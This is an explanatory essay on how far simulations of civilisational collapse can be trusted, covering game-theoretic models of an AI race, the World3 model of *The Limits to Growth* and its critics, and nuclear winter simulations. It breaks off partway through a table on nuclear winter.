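# Can simulations of civilisational collapse from a transformative technology be trusted?

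## What a simulated collapse claims, and the objections to it

A simulation is a set of rules that someone runs step by step, on a computer or by hand, to turn assumptions about the world into a course of events. Scientists first used computer simulations in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and the method has since spread to economics, epidemiology and most other fields. Some researchers have used it to ask whether civilisation could break down. *Limits to Growth*, which modelled population, industry and resources together, is the best-known older attempt, and AI 2027, which follows a race to build superhuman AI, is a recent one. The simulated collapse often starts with a transformative technology, meaning one that could change society on the scale of the industrial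 revolution. The modeller adds the technology, simulated governments, firms or people respond to it, and civilisation collapses by the end of the run. Critics and defenders disagree about how much such a result tells us about the real world.

Collapse here means a rapid, lasting loss of population, institutions and technical capacity, which may fall well short of extinction. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, adopts the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, emphasise capacity. Unlike a society with a bad government, which citizens can replace, a collapsed society lacks the organisation and materials that any government would need to provide food, housing and security. They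 add that the loss must harm most of the population and be hard to reverse. A simulation must therefore continue past the moment of greatest damage to show a collapse.

### From a technology to a collapse

Every forecast of this kind depends on a chain of four events. A technology with certain powers arrives at a certain time. Actors respond by adopting it, banning it, arming themselves with it or racing to get it first. Their responses together cause society-wide damage, which may be far more than any of them intended. Society then fails to recover.

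The chain is only as probable as all its links together. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four an 80 per cent chance, provided the earlier ones have held. The chance of the whole is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so a story in which every step is likely can still be less likely than not. (That figure covers only this one route. Other routes to collapse would add to the total risk.)

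A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date attached. A scenario is a course of events worked out from stated assumptions, with no claim that it will happen. Polhill and Edmonds (2023), in *Cognition and hypocognition*, describe the simulations of the Covid-19 pandemic in this conditional way, as giving politicians an estimate of the deaths, hospital admissions and costs that would follow if governments did not restrict contact, and leaving the decision to the politicians. Some claims fall in between. Steel and colleagues decline to predict a collapse from climate change or to give it a probability, but they hold that the risk is too large to neglect. Unlike a bare scenario, this is a claim about the actual world, so evidence can count against it.

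How strong the evidence must be depends on the claim. Predicting the year of a collapse requires a much better model than claiming that societies of a certain type tend to overshoot their resources and then decline.

### How modellers build and check a simulation

Some simulations consist of equations that connect totals, such as the number of people and the supply of food. In others, called agent-based simulations, the modeller gives each simulated person, firm or state its own rules and observes what they produce together. The economist Thomas Schelling built one in 1971, in which counters of two colours moved around a chessboard if too few of their neighbours shared their colour. The board became segregated even when the rules required only a few neighbours of the same colour, which illustrates how individual responses can add up to an outcome that no single rule called for.

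Every model combines structural assumptions, which set what affects what, with parameters, which are numbers such as a birth rate or the speed at which a resource runs down. Roman uses two theories to show how much the structure can matter. In Thomas Malthus's account of 1798, population growth leaves less food per person, and the shortage pushes the population back down. The economist Ester Boserup added a connection that no change to Malthus's birth rates could have introduced: a growing population also spurs better farming technology, which raises the supply of food. With that connection included, the same population growth need not end in famine, at least for a long while.

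Calibration means choosing parameters so that the model reproduces past data. In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes the inputs one by one to see which of them affect the result most. This can show that a simulated collapse depends on a single doubtful number, but it cannot detect an influence the modeller left out. A backtest compares the model's output with what has happened since the model was built. It is a harder test than calibration because the modeller could not have fitted the model to those events.

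Backtests of collapse have two weaknesses of their own. First, a model that ends in ruin and one that ends in stability may agree closely for decades before diverging, so a good match with the data from those decades does little to show which is right. Second, a warning can prompt action that prevents the outcome it predicted. *Guiding principles for modelling-based papers published in Futures* (Derbyshire, Beard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of early pandemic scenarios of rapid spread. Governments used them to justify strict quarantines, which slowed the virus and kept the scenarios from coming true. A naive backtest would count those scenarios as failures.

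### Three objections

The broadest objection is that the model is flawed. Simplification alone doesn't show this, since good models simplify too. The more serious objection is that the modeller chose the rules that produced the collapse, so the simulation only reproduces the modeller's assumptions. Derbyshire and colleagues provide much of the support for this objection. They quote the systems scientist John Sterman, who says a model's most important assumptions lie "in the blank spaces around" the variables on the screen. They also note that statistical models rely on past averages and relationships staying the same, whereas a transformative technology changes them. People also react to models. The economist Robert Lucas argued in the 1970s that a policy based on a model changes the behaviour economists used to estimate it. Similarly, governments that have read a forecast of collapse may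 no longer behave like the governments in the simulation.

Adding detail does not make a simulation reliable. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches, started in about 2007, and Google withdrew it in about 2015 because it relied on meaningless correlations. A model with two parameters did better. Roman has a similar worry about large agent-based models of past societies. Many other settings and design choices might have reproduced the same archaeological record. If so, the match shows little more than skill at fitting curves.

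This objection applies to the whole chain, because the modeller's rules join each link to the next. It is strongest at the stage where the responses add up, because nobody has watched a modern global society go through that stage. The classic epidemic models assume that people who have recovered cannot catch the disease again, and Polhill and Edmonds observe that evidence against this assumption weakens the models without necessarily making them useless. The objection also does not show that society is safe, because models can understate the danger too. A model fitted to a short record will usually miss the worst that can happen, because the worst is rarely in the record.

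Another objection is that one technology is too narrow a cause. It applies to the end of the chain, where damage adds up and, above all, society fails to recover. Roman argues against attributing past collapses to a single blow. The Minoans had lived through earlier earthquakes, the Romans had fought off barbarian attacks, and the Maya centres had long competed with one another, all without collapsing. Societies also tended at first to respond to shortages by becoming more complex, adding administrators and inventions to cope. Blaming the last earthquake or invasion is cherry-picking, and it doesn't explain why the society had become so fragile by then. On this view, a modeller who adds one technology to an otherwise healthy world and gets a collapse has probably left out the ways in which people adapt.

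The historical cases apply only in part. Most past catastrophes, as Roman also says, did not reach far enough to cause widespread collapse, but a technology that spreads everywhere might. The two objections are also hard to meet together. Roman's remedy for relying on single causes is to trace the feedback among many factors, preferably in mathematical form. That requires a bigger model, and bigger models are the hardest to check.

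Another objection is that rational actors would respond differently than the simulation shows. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this case about a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state would join such a race only if it believed the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. But that prospect would give its rival good reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would also be a mortal danger to its owner if the owner lost control of it. Even under control, it would give the few people who ran it overwhelming power at home. Well-informed states that care about survival would therefore prefer that nobody raced. If simulated governments know all this and race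 anyway, a critic may suspect that the modeller made them irrational to produce a collapse.

A defender can reply that real people are not so rational. Roman finds no empirical justification for assuming rational behaviour in economic models of past societies, and Polhill and Edmonds see no reason to believe that humans, alone or in groups, can necessarily make effective decisions in complex situations. This reply has some force, but the modeller must then say how irrational the actors are, and why. The defender does better to concede that the actors are perfectly rational and show that the disaster still happens.

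### What "rational" means

The better reply is that choices that are sensible for each actor can together leave them all worse off, which is known as a collective action failure. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces the idea in international politics to the "security dilemma", a term that the political scientist John Herz coined and Robert Jervis later developed. Each state has a reason to arm, whatever the others do. All would be better off if none armed, but no authority above them can enforce an agreement not to.

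Much of the dispute comes from the word "rational", which people use in three ways. The first refers to a single wise decision-maker who chooses for everyone, compares the outcomes as a whole, and stops before the disaster. Anyone who says that humanity would never be so stupid is imagining this person, but no such decision-maker exists.

In game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, the word refers to rivals who each pursue their own interest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) write in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a rational player picks the strategy that best serves its preferences, given what it expects the others to do. Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how the realist theory of international relations works. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence if it built one, and a 20 per cent chance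 that China will build one if the United States holds back. It thinks a Chinese superintelligence would lead to either Chinese dominance or a loss of control, and regards both as just as catastrophic as losing control of its own. The United States therefore builds one, because the risk of catastrophe is lower. Nobody has miscalculated, and China could reason in the same way.

The most demanding sense adds trust in one another's rationality. Game theorists call this common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all the actors are rational, all know it, all know that all know it, and so on. Even then, whether rivals reach a safe outcome depends on the payoffs.

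### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A simulation can consistently show rational governments racing into disaster. Suppose two rival governments, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual racing is its only equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. A single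 wise decision-maker would choose mutual restraint, which has the highest total payoff, 6. Common knowledge of rationality does not help the rivals, because if A knows that B is rational, A knows that B will race.

So far, though, the table leaves out the danger of the technology itself. Suppose that a race, even with only one runner, brings a disaster that costs each rival 4, including a rival who held back. Roussel and colleagues call such a loss a public cost. Subtract 4 from both payoffs wherever somebody races:

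| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −4, 1 |
| A races | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

Now, if B holds back, A does better to hold back too (3 against 1). If B races, A still does better to race (−3 against −4). Each wants to hold back if and only if the other does, so this is a coordination game with two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Katzke and Futerman call this game a trust dilemma and think that a race to superintelligence is one.

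The change happens when the shared loss exceeds 2, the amount that A gains in the first table by racing against a rival who holds back (5 − 3). Below that, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. With a loss of 1.5, for example, mutual racing leaves each side with −0.5, but racing is still each side's best choice. The loss can also be a risk, since a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 is equivalent to a certain loss of 4 for players who go by averages. The players' choices depend on the loss they expect, so a government that thinks the danger is slight is still playing the first game, even if its rival is playing the second.

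Even when both see the danger, they need some confidence in each other. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B will hold back. A can expect 3*q* − 4(1 − *q*) from holding back and *q* − 3(1 − *q*) from racing, so holding back is better for A when *q* is more than one third. If the shared loss were 2.5 instead of 4, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure that B would hold back. A greater danger thus makes restraint easier by reducing the trust it requires. But common knowledge that both are rational is not enough to create that trust, because a rational A who expects a rational B to race will also race. Formal models of races add complications, such as a lead for one side.

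The switch can also reverse. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports experiments in which the fear of crossing a dangerous threshold turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and cooperation became almost certain. In the same study, the game turned back into a prisoner's dilemma when the players did not know where the threshold lay. The arithmetic above suggests a reason. A player who cannot tell whether its own step will cross the threshold expects to lose less by taking it, and takes it once that expected loss is smaller than what it stands to gain.

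## Whole-world models and their track record

A whole-world model represents civilisation as a few totals, such as population or the stock of resources, and calculates how they change over a century or more. Researchers have had fifty years to compare the best-known of these models, World3, with real events. But a recent model shows more easily how they work, because it is simple enough to check with a calculator.

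### Ten futures over a thousand years

Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures for humanity over 1,000 years. They wanted to know how long a technological civilisation stays active, partly because this affects our chances of detecting one elsewhere in the galaxy. They ran each scenario 200 times, with small random changes to most of the numbers. In seven of the ten, civilisation collapsed in every run.

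The model tracks technological capacity and a stock of resources. In each active year, capacity rises by a fixed amount and the stock falls by a fixed amount. Civilisation collapses if the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes. The hazard rate is the chance of such a disaster in any one year, given that none has struck yet. After a collapse, part of the technology survives, the stock drops to zero and civilisation lies dormant for some decades. It then restarts with a set fraction of its original resources.

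The table gives the main inputs for each scenario. Dividing the starting stock by the yearly use gives the number of years it will last.

| Scenario | Starting stock | Used per year | Years until the stock is gone | Hazard rate per year | Runs with a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 400 | 1.2 | 333 | 0.003 | all |
| Wild West | 700 | 1.5 | 467 | 0.001 | all |
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | never | 0 | none |
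| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 240 | 0 | all |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 0.0005 | about a third |
| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 1.0 | 1,600 | 0.005 | all |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 267 | 0.001 | all |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 615 | 0 | all |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 692 | 0 | all |
| Out of Eden | 2,700 | 0 | never | 0 | none |

Deus Ex Machina is a future of aggressive technological expansion. By division, its stock lasts 692 years, and Blanco and colleagues report an average of 689 years to the first collapse. Civilisation then lies dormant for 70 years and restarts with 35 per cent of the original stock, which lasts another 242 years. The second collapse therefore falls at about year 1,005, just after the simulation ends. Because the numbers vary a little between runs, the second collapse should happen before the simulation ends in roughly half of them,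 which is consistent with the reported average of about 1.5 collapses.

The result for Living with the Land is just as easy to recalculate. The stock lasts 240 years. Each recovery takes 100 years and restores a tenth of the stock, enough for 24 more years of activity. Civilisation is active for the first 240 years and then for six spells of 24 years, which makes 384 years out of 1,000, close to the reported share of 0.381. In Sword of Damocles the stock would outlast the simulation, so the hazard rate determines nearly all of the result. An event with a chance of 0.005 a year takes 200 years on average to occur, and the simulated collapses began at about that point.

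The scenarios' assumptions settled the "seven out of ten" result before anyone ran the simulation. Six of the seven scenarios that collapse run out of resources by about year 700 at the latest, and random changes of around 5 per cent are too small to make those resources last until year 1,000. The seventh, Sword of Damocles, has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 years without a disaster. Golden Age and Out of Eden use up nothing and face no hazard, so they cannot collapse. Repeating each scenario 200 times shows how much the random changes matter, but it adds no evidence about the world, because every run of a scenario follows the same rules with nearly the same numbers. The result also does not mean a 70 per cent chance of collapse, because the ten scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures.

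### Where the technology comes in

Technology cannot bring civilisation down under the model's rules, despite names like Transhumanism and Deus Ex Machina. Technological capacity appears in neither condition for collapse, and it does not change the stock, the yearly use or the hazard rate. If it were multiplied by a thousand, every collapse would still come in the same year. This also explains why Blanco and colleagues found that the share of technology that survives a collapse had a negligible effect on all the outcomes they measured, and so left it out of their sensitivity analysis. Under their rules it can have no effect on those outcomes, because it changes only the capacity and the capacity changes nothing else.

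Technology does enter earlier, when the modellers choose the numbers. They gave Deus Ex Machina a fairly high rate of resource use to reflect the demands of its expansion, and their hazard rates represent outside dangers, including misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend). The modellers have therefore already decided how dangerous the technology is, and the simulation calculates a date from their decision. No simulated government, firm or person responds to anything, so the model leaves out both the responses that could lead from a technology to a collapse and the way those responses combine.

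Blanco and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that their values for the depth of a collapse, the length of the recovery and the share of resources recovered are "not based on empirical observation", and they list the missing connection between technology and resources as a limitation. They defend the model as a way to explore contrasting futures and find useful interventions. A seed vault, for example, might raise the share of resources that survives a collapse. The model is a reasonable way to organise one's thoughts about recovery.

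The comparison between levers is harder to defend. The abstract suggests that cutting resource consumption may matter at least as much as reducing existential hazards. The modellers varied yearly resource use between 0.1 and 2.5, and the hazard rate between 0 and 0.005. At a yearly use of 0.1, the stock in Deus Ex Machina would last 9,000 years, so this lever alone removes the collapse. In three of the seven collapsing scenarios, the hazard rate was already zero and could not be lowered. In Sword of Damocles, where the modellers had set a high hazard rate, it was the most important lever. The ranking follows from starting values and ranges that are not based on measurement.

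Striking probabilities can arise in the same way. *Modeling the effects of natural disasters, wars, and migrations on sustainability* (2024) reports 1,000 runs of HANDY (Human and Nature Dynamics), a model of pre-industrial societies, with random shocks added. When people used up nature at four or more times the rate that the modellers treat as optimal, more than 40 or even 60 per cent of the runs had collapsed after 1,000 years. At the two lowest rates, no run collapsed. Summarising this as "a 60 per cent chance of collapse" would be misleading, because it leaves out the rate of use that produced the number. Running the model more often cannot show whether any real society uses up its resources that fast.

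Some modellers label their work more carefully. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026), which models resources and waste on a planetary scale, includes a warning that it is "not a calibrated prediction of planetary collapse". Some of its equations take a particular form because that form is easy to solve, and the model omits trade, adaptation, political conflict and technological change that responds to events. Readers can therefore see that it could not have found ways to avoid collapse through trade, adaptation or new technology developed in response.

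### How World3 produces a collapse

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is a more serious case because it modelled how the parts of the world economy affect one another. The Club of Rome, a loosely organised group seeking new approaches to social and environmental problems, commissioned it. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had sketched his first model of the world on the flight home from one of the Club's meetings in 1970. He published his model separately, and his former student Dennis Meadows led the team that built the larger version, World3.

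*Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012) translated the whole program line by line to find out how it worked, and counted about 150 equations. Twelve keep track of stocks, such as people, farmland, factories and non-renewable resources. A stock's new level is its old level plus what has flowed in, minus what has flowed out, like water in a bath. Another 21 equations set the flows, such as births, investment and extraction. The rest carry information from one part of the model to another. Together, the equations need more than 400 constants and starting values.

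Two feedback loops make the simulated world grow. More people have more children, who have children of their own 15 to 30 years later, and more factories produce more goods that people can invest in further factories. Growth then runs into limits such as the supply of farmland, and overshoots them because the effects of passing them are delayed. With the original settings, for example, pollution takes 20 years to do its harm, so by the time the damage appears, another 20 years of growth have added more pollution whose harm is still to come.

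In the standard run, for which the team added no new policies or technologies, decline begins when non-renewable resources become scarce. Herrington (2021) explains in *Update to Limits to Growth* that industry must then put increasing amounts of its capital into extracting them, which leaves less for farming, health care and new factories. Industrial output falls, then food, then population, and the resources are gone by the middle of the twenty-first century.

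Doubling the resources does not prevent collapse in the simulated world. Industry grows for longer and produces enough pollution to cause the collapse instead. Doubling helps so little partly because steady growth quickly uses up any fixed amount. Suppose a resource would last 100 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 3 per cent a year, it lasts only about 46 years. Twice as much would last about 65 years, which is less than two decades longer.

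This result is more interesting than anything in the thousand-year simulation, because few people would have guessed from the list of equations that relieving one shortage mainly brings on the next problem. The outputs of World3 follow from its inputs, as any model's do, just as a proof in geometry follows from its axioms. The objection that a simulation restates its assumptions is only damaging if nobody has good independent reasons to believe them. Critics of World3 attacked the grounds for its assumptions.

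### The dispute over the inputs

The economist William Nordhaus began the attack in 1973 with a paper on Forrester's earlier and smaller model, subtitled "Measurements Without Data". He complained that none of the model's relationships or variables came from actual data or empirical studies. He also mocked its prediction that the world's material standard of living would peak in 1990 and then decline (quoted from his paper in MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen*, 2020).

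Forrester and his colleagues replied in 1974. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the model, recounts the exchange in his essay *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018). Nordhaus had taken one equation about birth rates, held everything else constant, and compared the result with figures from real countries. In the full model several things change at once, and when Forrester ran all the equations together, birth rates moved with income roughly as the data showed. Bardi adds that both teams took their constants from historical data where they could, and that Newton did not find his law of gravitation by fitting curves either.

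Forrester's reply refutes the birth-rate example, but the comparison with Newton is less convincing. People believe Newton's law because it predicted the movements of planets with great precision, and a world model would need similar predictive success to be believed. The *Limits* team also never estimated the uncertainty in its 400 constants. Nordhaus later softened his criticism in *Lethal Model 2* (Nordhaus, 1992), his review of an updated version of the book, where he acknowledged that the team seemed to have tried to fit some equations, such as those for population, to the available data.

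Structural assumptions are harder to defend with data than constants are. In World3, life expectancy depends on health services, food, pollution and crowding, and a modeller could either add these four influences or multiply them. If health services disappear, adding removes only their benefit, while multiplying reduces life expectancy to zero. The *Limits* team multiplied them, then restricted the result to between 20 and 80 years. American Scientist does not call this wrong, and it may not be. But it is one of many such choices in the model, and readers could not tell from the book's graphs that it had been made.

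The most important choice concerned technology. A group at the University of Sussex wrote a rebuttal longer than the original book, *Models of Doom* (1973), in which they argued that World3 gave too little credit to people's ability to invent their way out of shortages. Nordhaus later showed with a small growth model how much depends on this. In his model, people produce goods from labour, capital, land and natural resources. Let *n* be the yearly growth of population, *d* the yearly decline in the supply of resources, and *p* the yearly rate of technical progress. With his estimates of how much each input contributes, income per person grows each year by

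1.25*p* − 0.25*n* − 0.125*d*

He set population growth at 1 per cent a year and the decline in resources at 0.5 per cent. Without technical progress, income per person shrinks by about 0.3 per cent a year, and after a century people are roughly a quarter poorer. With progress of 1 per cent a year, income per person grows by about 0.9 per cent a year, and after a century people are two and a half times as rich. Income per person stays constant when progress is 0.25 per cent a year. The historical rate of progress in developed countries has been between 1 and 2 per cent.

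This also changes what the *Limits* team's own tests show. The team doubled the resources, doubled farm output and removed the limits on pollution, and the model usually still collapsed. They took this as a sign that the result was robust. Nordhaus replied that none of these changes touched the assumptions that made decline inevitable, and that nobody should be surprised by dead rabbits when "nothing but dead bunnies have been put in". A single doubling does not represent steady progress, which raises a limit every year.

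Nordhaus's own model is open to the same complaint. It uses a standard formula in which labour and capital can always substitute for a scarce resource, so the simulated economy never depends on one it cannot replace. Nordhaus recognises this, and writes that if some resource really is essential, even a perfect market cannot prevent decline, because prices can signal an absolute scarcity but cannot end it. He concludes that only evidence about substitution, population and technical progress can settle the argument.

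Herrington, defending World3, also says that critics ignored the scenarios with very optimistic assumptions about invention. This defence works better for the 2004 version of the model, which includes technology that adapts to problems as they arise. In that version's most technology-friendly scenario, progress continues at 4 per cent a year and the simulated world avoids a collapse, but it still declines because the technology costs more and more. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how expensive it will be to keep solving problems, a much narrower question than whether growth has limits.

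Critics and defenders also disagreed about how easily the results change. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites a 1976 examination which found the model so sensitive to some parameters that the team must have tuned them to get the published results. Defenders answer that the exact numbers matter less than the general pattern. In 1992 the *Limits* team wrote that they had tried thousands of runs over the years, and that overshoot and collapse was by far the most frequent outcome. Those runs show that the collapse doesn't depend on one particular parameter value. But they all share the same model structure, so they can't show that the structure is right, and they don't count as thousands of separate pieces of evidence, just as the 200 runs of each future in the thousand-year simulation didn't count as 200.

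### Scenario or forecast?

Meadows and her colleagues have always said that *Limits* was not making predictions, and that its graphs only illustrate how a system of this kind tends to behave. In the terms used here, they were offering scenarios. But the 1972 book also claims that, without a major change in the present system, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Forrester went further and advised a committee of the US Congress to curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth, though an illustration is not enough to justify such advice.

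Some critics have also been careless, dismissing *The Limits to Growth* because the world did not run out of resources by 1990. Herrington points out that the book never made that claim, and that the turning points in its graphs come after 2000. A fair test has to use the output of World3, the book's own model, and the 1990 peak in living standards came from Forrester's earlier model.

### Fifty years of data

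Graham Turner published the first systematic comparisons in 2008, 2012 and 2014. He compared world data with three of the twelve original scenarios: the standard run, one with comprehensive technology and one in which society deliberately stabilises itself. The standard run came closest each time. This widely quoted result shows only that the standard run fit the data better than two others. Turner did not test the version with doubled resources.

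Herrington repeated the exercise with the 2004 version of the model and added that fourth scenario. She compared ten variables, including population, food per person, pollution and human welfare, with real data ending between 2015 and 2020. She counted a match if, at the end of the period, the simulated value was within 20 per cent of the real one and its rate of change was within 50 per cent. She also calculated the average gap over the whole period as a share of the average real value.

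By these standards the values fit well for nearly everything except pollution. Herrington (2022), in *The Limits to Growth model*, a follow-up for the Club of Rome, called the model "still prescient 50 years later", though all four scenarios fit fairly well. She counted how often each scenario came closest to the data, crediting ties to every scenario involved: seven times for the technology scenario, six for doubled resources, four for the standard run and three for the stabilised world. The technology scenario ends in a moderate decline and the doubled-resources scenario in a clear collapse, but the two barely differ before 2020.

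World3 matched the data less well on rates of change than on values. In the standard run, food per person at the end of the period was 15 per cent too low. Herrington's figures also imply that, in all four scenarios, it was moving in the opposite direction from real food supply over the last five years of data. She fairly warns that percentage errors in rates of change can look dramatic when the real change is small, but that doesn't explain why the direction was wrong in all four. The error matters because food per person was projected to start falling early. In the main scenario of the 1992 update, as Nordhaus reports, it peaks in 1994 and falls by 40 per cent over the next three decades. No such fall has happened. Food is a rare case in which people can check World3 after a predicted turning point, and the prediction was wrong, at least on timing.

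In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters until the simulation matched the past 50 years as closely as possible. The overall error, a weighted average of the gaps between simulated and observed values for eight variables, fell by 18 per cent, from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272. The recalibrated simulation still ends in a collapse caused by a lack of resources, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later.

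This is calibration, so it cannot count as a successful prediction. A good fit can also hide problems in the parameters. The calibration raised the average life of industrial capital from 2 years to 15, and the delay before pollution does harm from 20 years to more than 110. It set the share of working-age people in the labour force at 1.02, which is impossible because a share cannot exceed 1. An impossible value is probably compensating for an error elsewhere in the model. The fit improved for industry, pollution and services but worsened for food and resources, and the error for human welfare doubled.

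Nebel and colleagues also found that the standard run fit the data slightly better than the version with doubled resources, with errors of 0.332 and 0.347. Herrington had found the reverse. Both studies used the same version of the model and similar data, but they measured and weighted the errors differently. The standard run collapses from a shortage of resources and the doubled-resources run from pollution, so the data do not yet show which danger is greater, even if one accepts the model.

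Much of the difficulty is that nobody can directly measure non-renewable resources or pollution as World3 defines them. The model lumps all non-renewable materials into "resource units" and all pollution into a single number, so researchers have to use stand-ins such as fossil fuel use and carbon dioxide in the air. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) had already noted in an earlier recalibration, *Understanding Global Systems Today*, that the available data are a poor basis for assessing these measures. Population is easier to count, and the standard run's error for it is only about 2 per cent. The model therefore fits best for a variable that declines after the others, while the two that set off the collapse are the hardest to check.

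### Testing a model before its turning point

How much a good fit so far should raise anyone's belief in the collapse depends on how well the alternatives fit. Suppose someone thinks that a collapse and a soft landing are equally likely, and that either would have had a 90 per cent chance of producing data like those we have seen. The data should not change this person's view. If a soft landing had only a 60 per cent chance of producing such data, the probability of collapse would rise from 50 to 60 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6)). Herrington's comparison is close to the first case. As Jehn (2023) puts it in *Simulating the end of the world*, a review of collapse models, we know only that the data have not falsified World3 so far.

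The fit is still evidence against any model in which population or industry levelled off decades ago, and it shows that the *Limits* team had a reasonable grasp of how the world was growing.

An older forecast shows how badly a curve can mislead when it is extended beyond its data. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had found that the growth of the world's population followed a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever faster and reaches infinity at a definite date. The predicted doomsday came from this formula. An infinite population is impossible, so growth had to leave the curve before then. It has done so without a catastrophe, as the title of *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) reflects. World3 is much better than this because it includes reasons for growth to stop, but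 a good match with data from the years of growth does not test those reasons.

The next few years should be more informative, because Nebel and colleagues date the start of the collapse in their version to between 2024 and 2030, though they warn that the timing of the peak is unreliable. They see possible early signs in human welfare, which fell from 2019, and in the world death rate, which rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. But those are the years of the Covid-19 pandemic, and they say the model cannot reproduce such short-term events. Only a decline that outlasts the pandemic, in several variables and in the right order, would favour the collapse scenarios over the gentler ones.

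Nebel and colleagues consider their version of World3 valid only for the rising part of the curves. World3 keeps the relationships between its variables fixed, whereas people in a real crisis would change how they farm, trade and govern. The model might therefore correctly predict the end of growth but be wrong about everything after it, including how far output and population fall and whether they recover, and so about whether the decline amounts to a collapse.

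Climate models also run many decades ahead and have earned more trust. American Scientist compares them with World3, which likewise adds up flows step by step and depends on feedback. Hundreds of researchers in competing groups have spent decades improving climate models, using carefully checked measurements, whereas about a dozen people built World3 in a year or two. The greatest difference is that physicists know how air responds to heating and how its molecules absorb radiation, and can test this in a laboratory, but nobody has comparably reliable laws for how a society responds when its resources run short.

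## Simulations of nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the severe, years-long cooling that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked the sun. It is the best-studied simulated disaster from a single technology. Unlike the World3 team, its modellers have tested physical laws for much of what they simulate, but these laws don't cover every step from war to famine. Some steps depend on what people decide, and researchers still disagree about one physical step, the rise of the smoke.

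### From a column of air to a whole climate

In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the first famous calculation of nuclear winter in *Science*, known as TTAPS after their initials. They adapted models of volcanic eruptions to wars of several thousand megatons (one megaton equals a million tonnes of TNT). In their model, smoke and dust cut the average light to a few per cent of normal, and temperatures on land fell to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons could bring freezing weather in summer if all of it fell on large cities. The model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no winds and no oceans to supply heat, so the team warned that the real cooling would be smaller, especially near coasts.

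Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, reported in *Foreign Affairs* in 1986 that their three-dimensional model, which included the warmth of the oceans, produced well under half the summer cooling that TTAPS had found. They compared the outcome to autumn rather than winter. They still expected serious harm but saw no real prospect of human extinction.

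*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that larger studies in the same decade also softened the most extreme predictions, but confirmed that a war between the superpowers would cool the planet catastrophically. Interest faded as the Cold War ended. Alan Robock, Toon and others revived it with *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007), which simulated 100 Hiroshima-size bombs dropped on subtropical cities, using less than 0.03 per cent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals. The cooling was smaller than in the old superpower simulations, but it lasted longer. Sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, where rain could not wash it out. The older models had not represented this rise adequately.

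In *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) put 150 million tonnes of soot into two different climate models. In both, the Earth's surface cooled by more than 8 °C on average. In one model the soot particles could clump together, which made them fall out of the air sooner but did not reduce the effects on the climate.

Improvements to the physics since 1983 made the simulated winter milder at one point and longer-lasting at another, which is some reassurance that the modellers were not simply looking for the worst outcome. However, Coupe and colleagues took the 150 million tonnes of soot as an input. Their simulation shows what that much soot would do, and other work has to show that a war would produce it.

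### What researchers have measured, modelled and assumed

The table follows the chain from the war to the famine.

| Step | Main inputs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons used | Number, size and timing | Assumed |
| Targets | How many bombs fall on cities | Assumed |
| Fuel burnt | Burnable material on the ground, share that burns | Estimated from population and building data |
| Soot produced | Soot per tonne of fuel | Measured in other fires, uncertain for cities |
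| Soot lofted | Height of the smoke, share lost to rain | Assumed in most climate studies, modelled in a few |
| Cooling | Effect of soot on sunlight, air and oceans | Modelled from tested physics |
| Crop loss | Response of plants to cold, dark and drought | Modelled, with checks against ordinary harvests |
| Famine | Trade, rationing, use of animal feed | Assumed |

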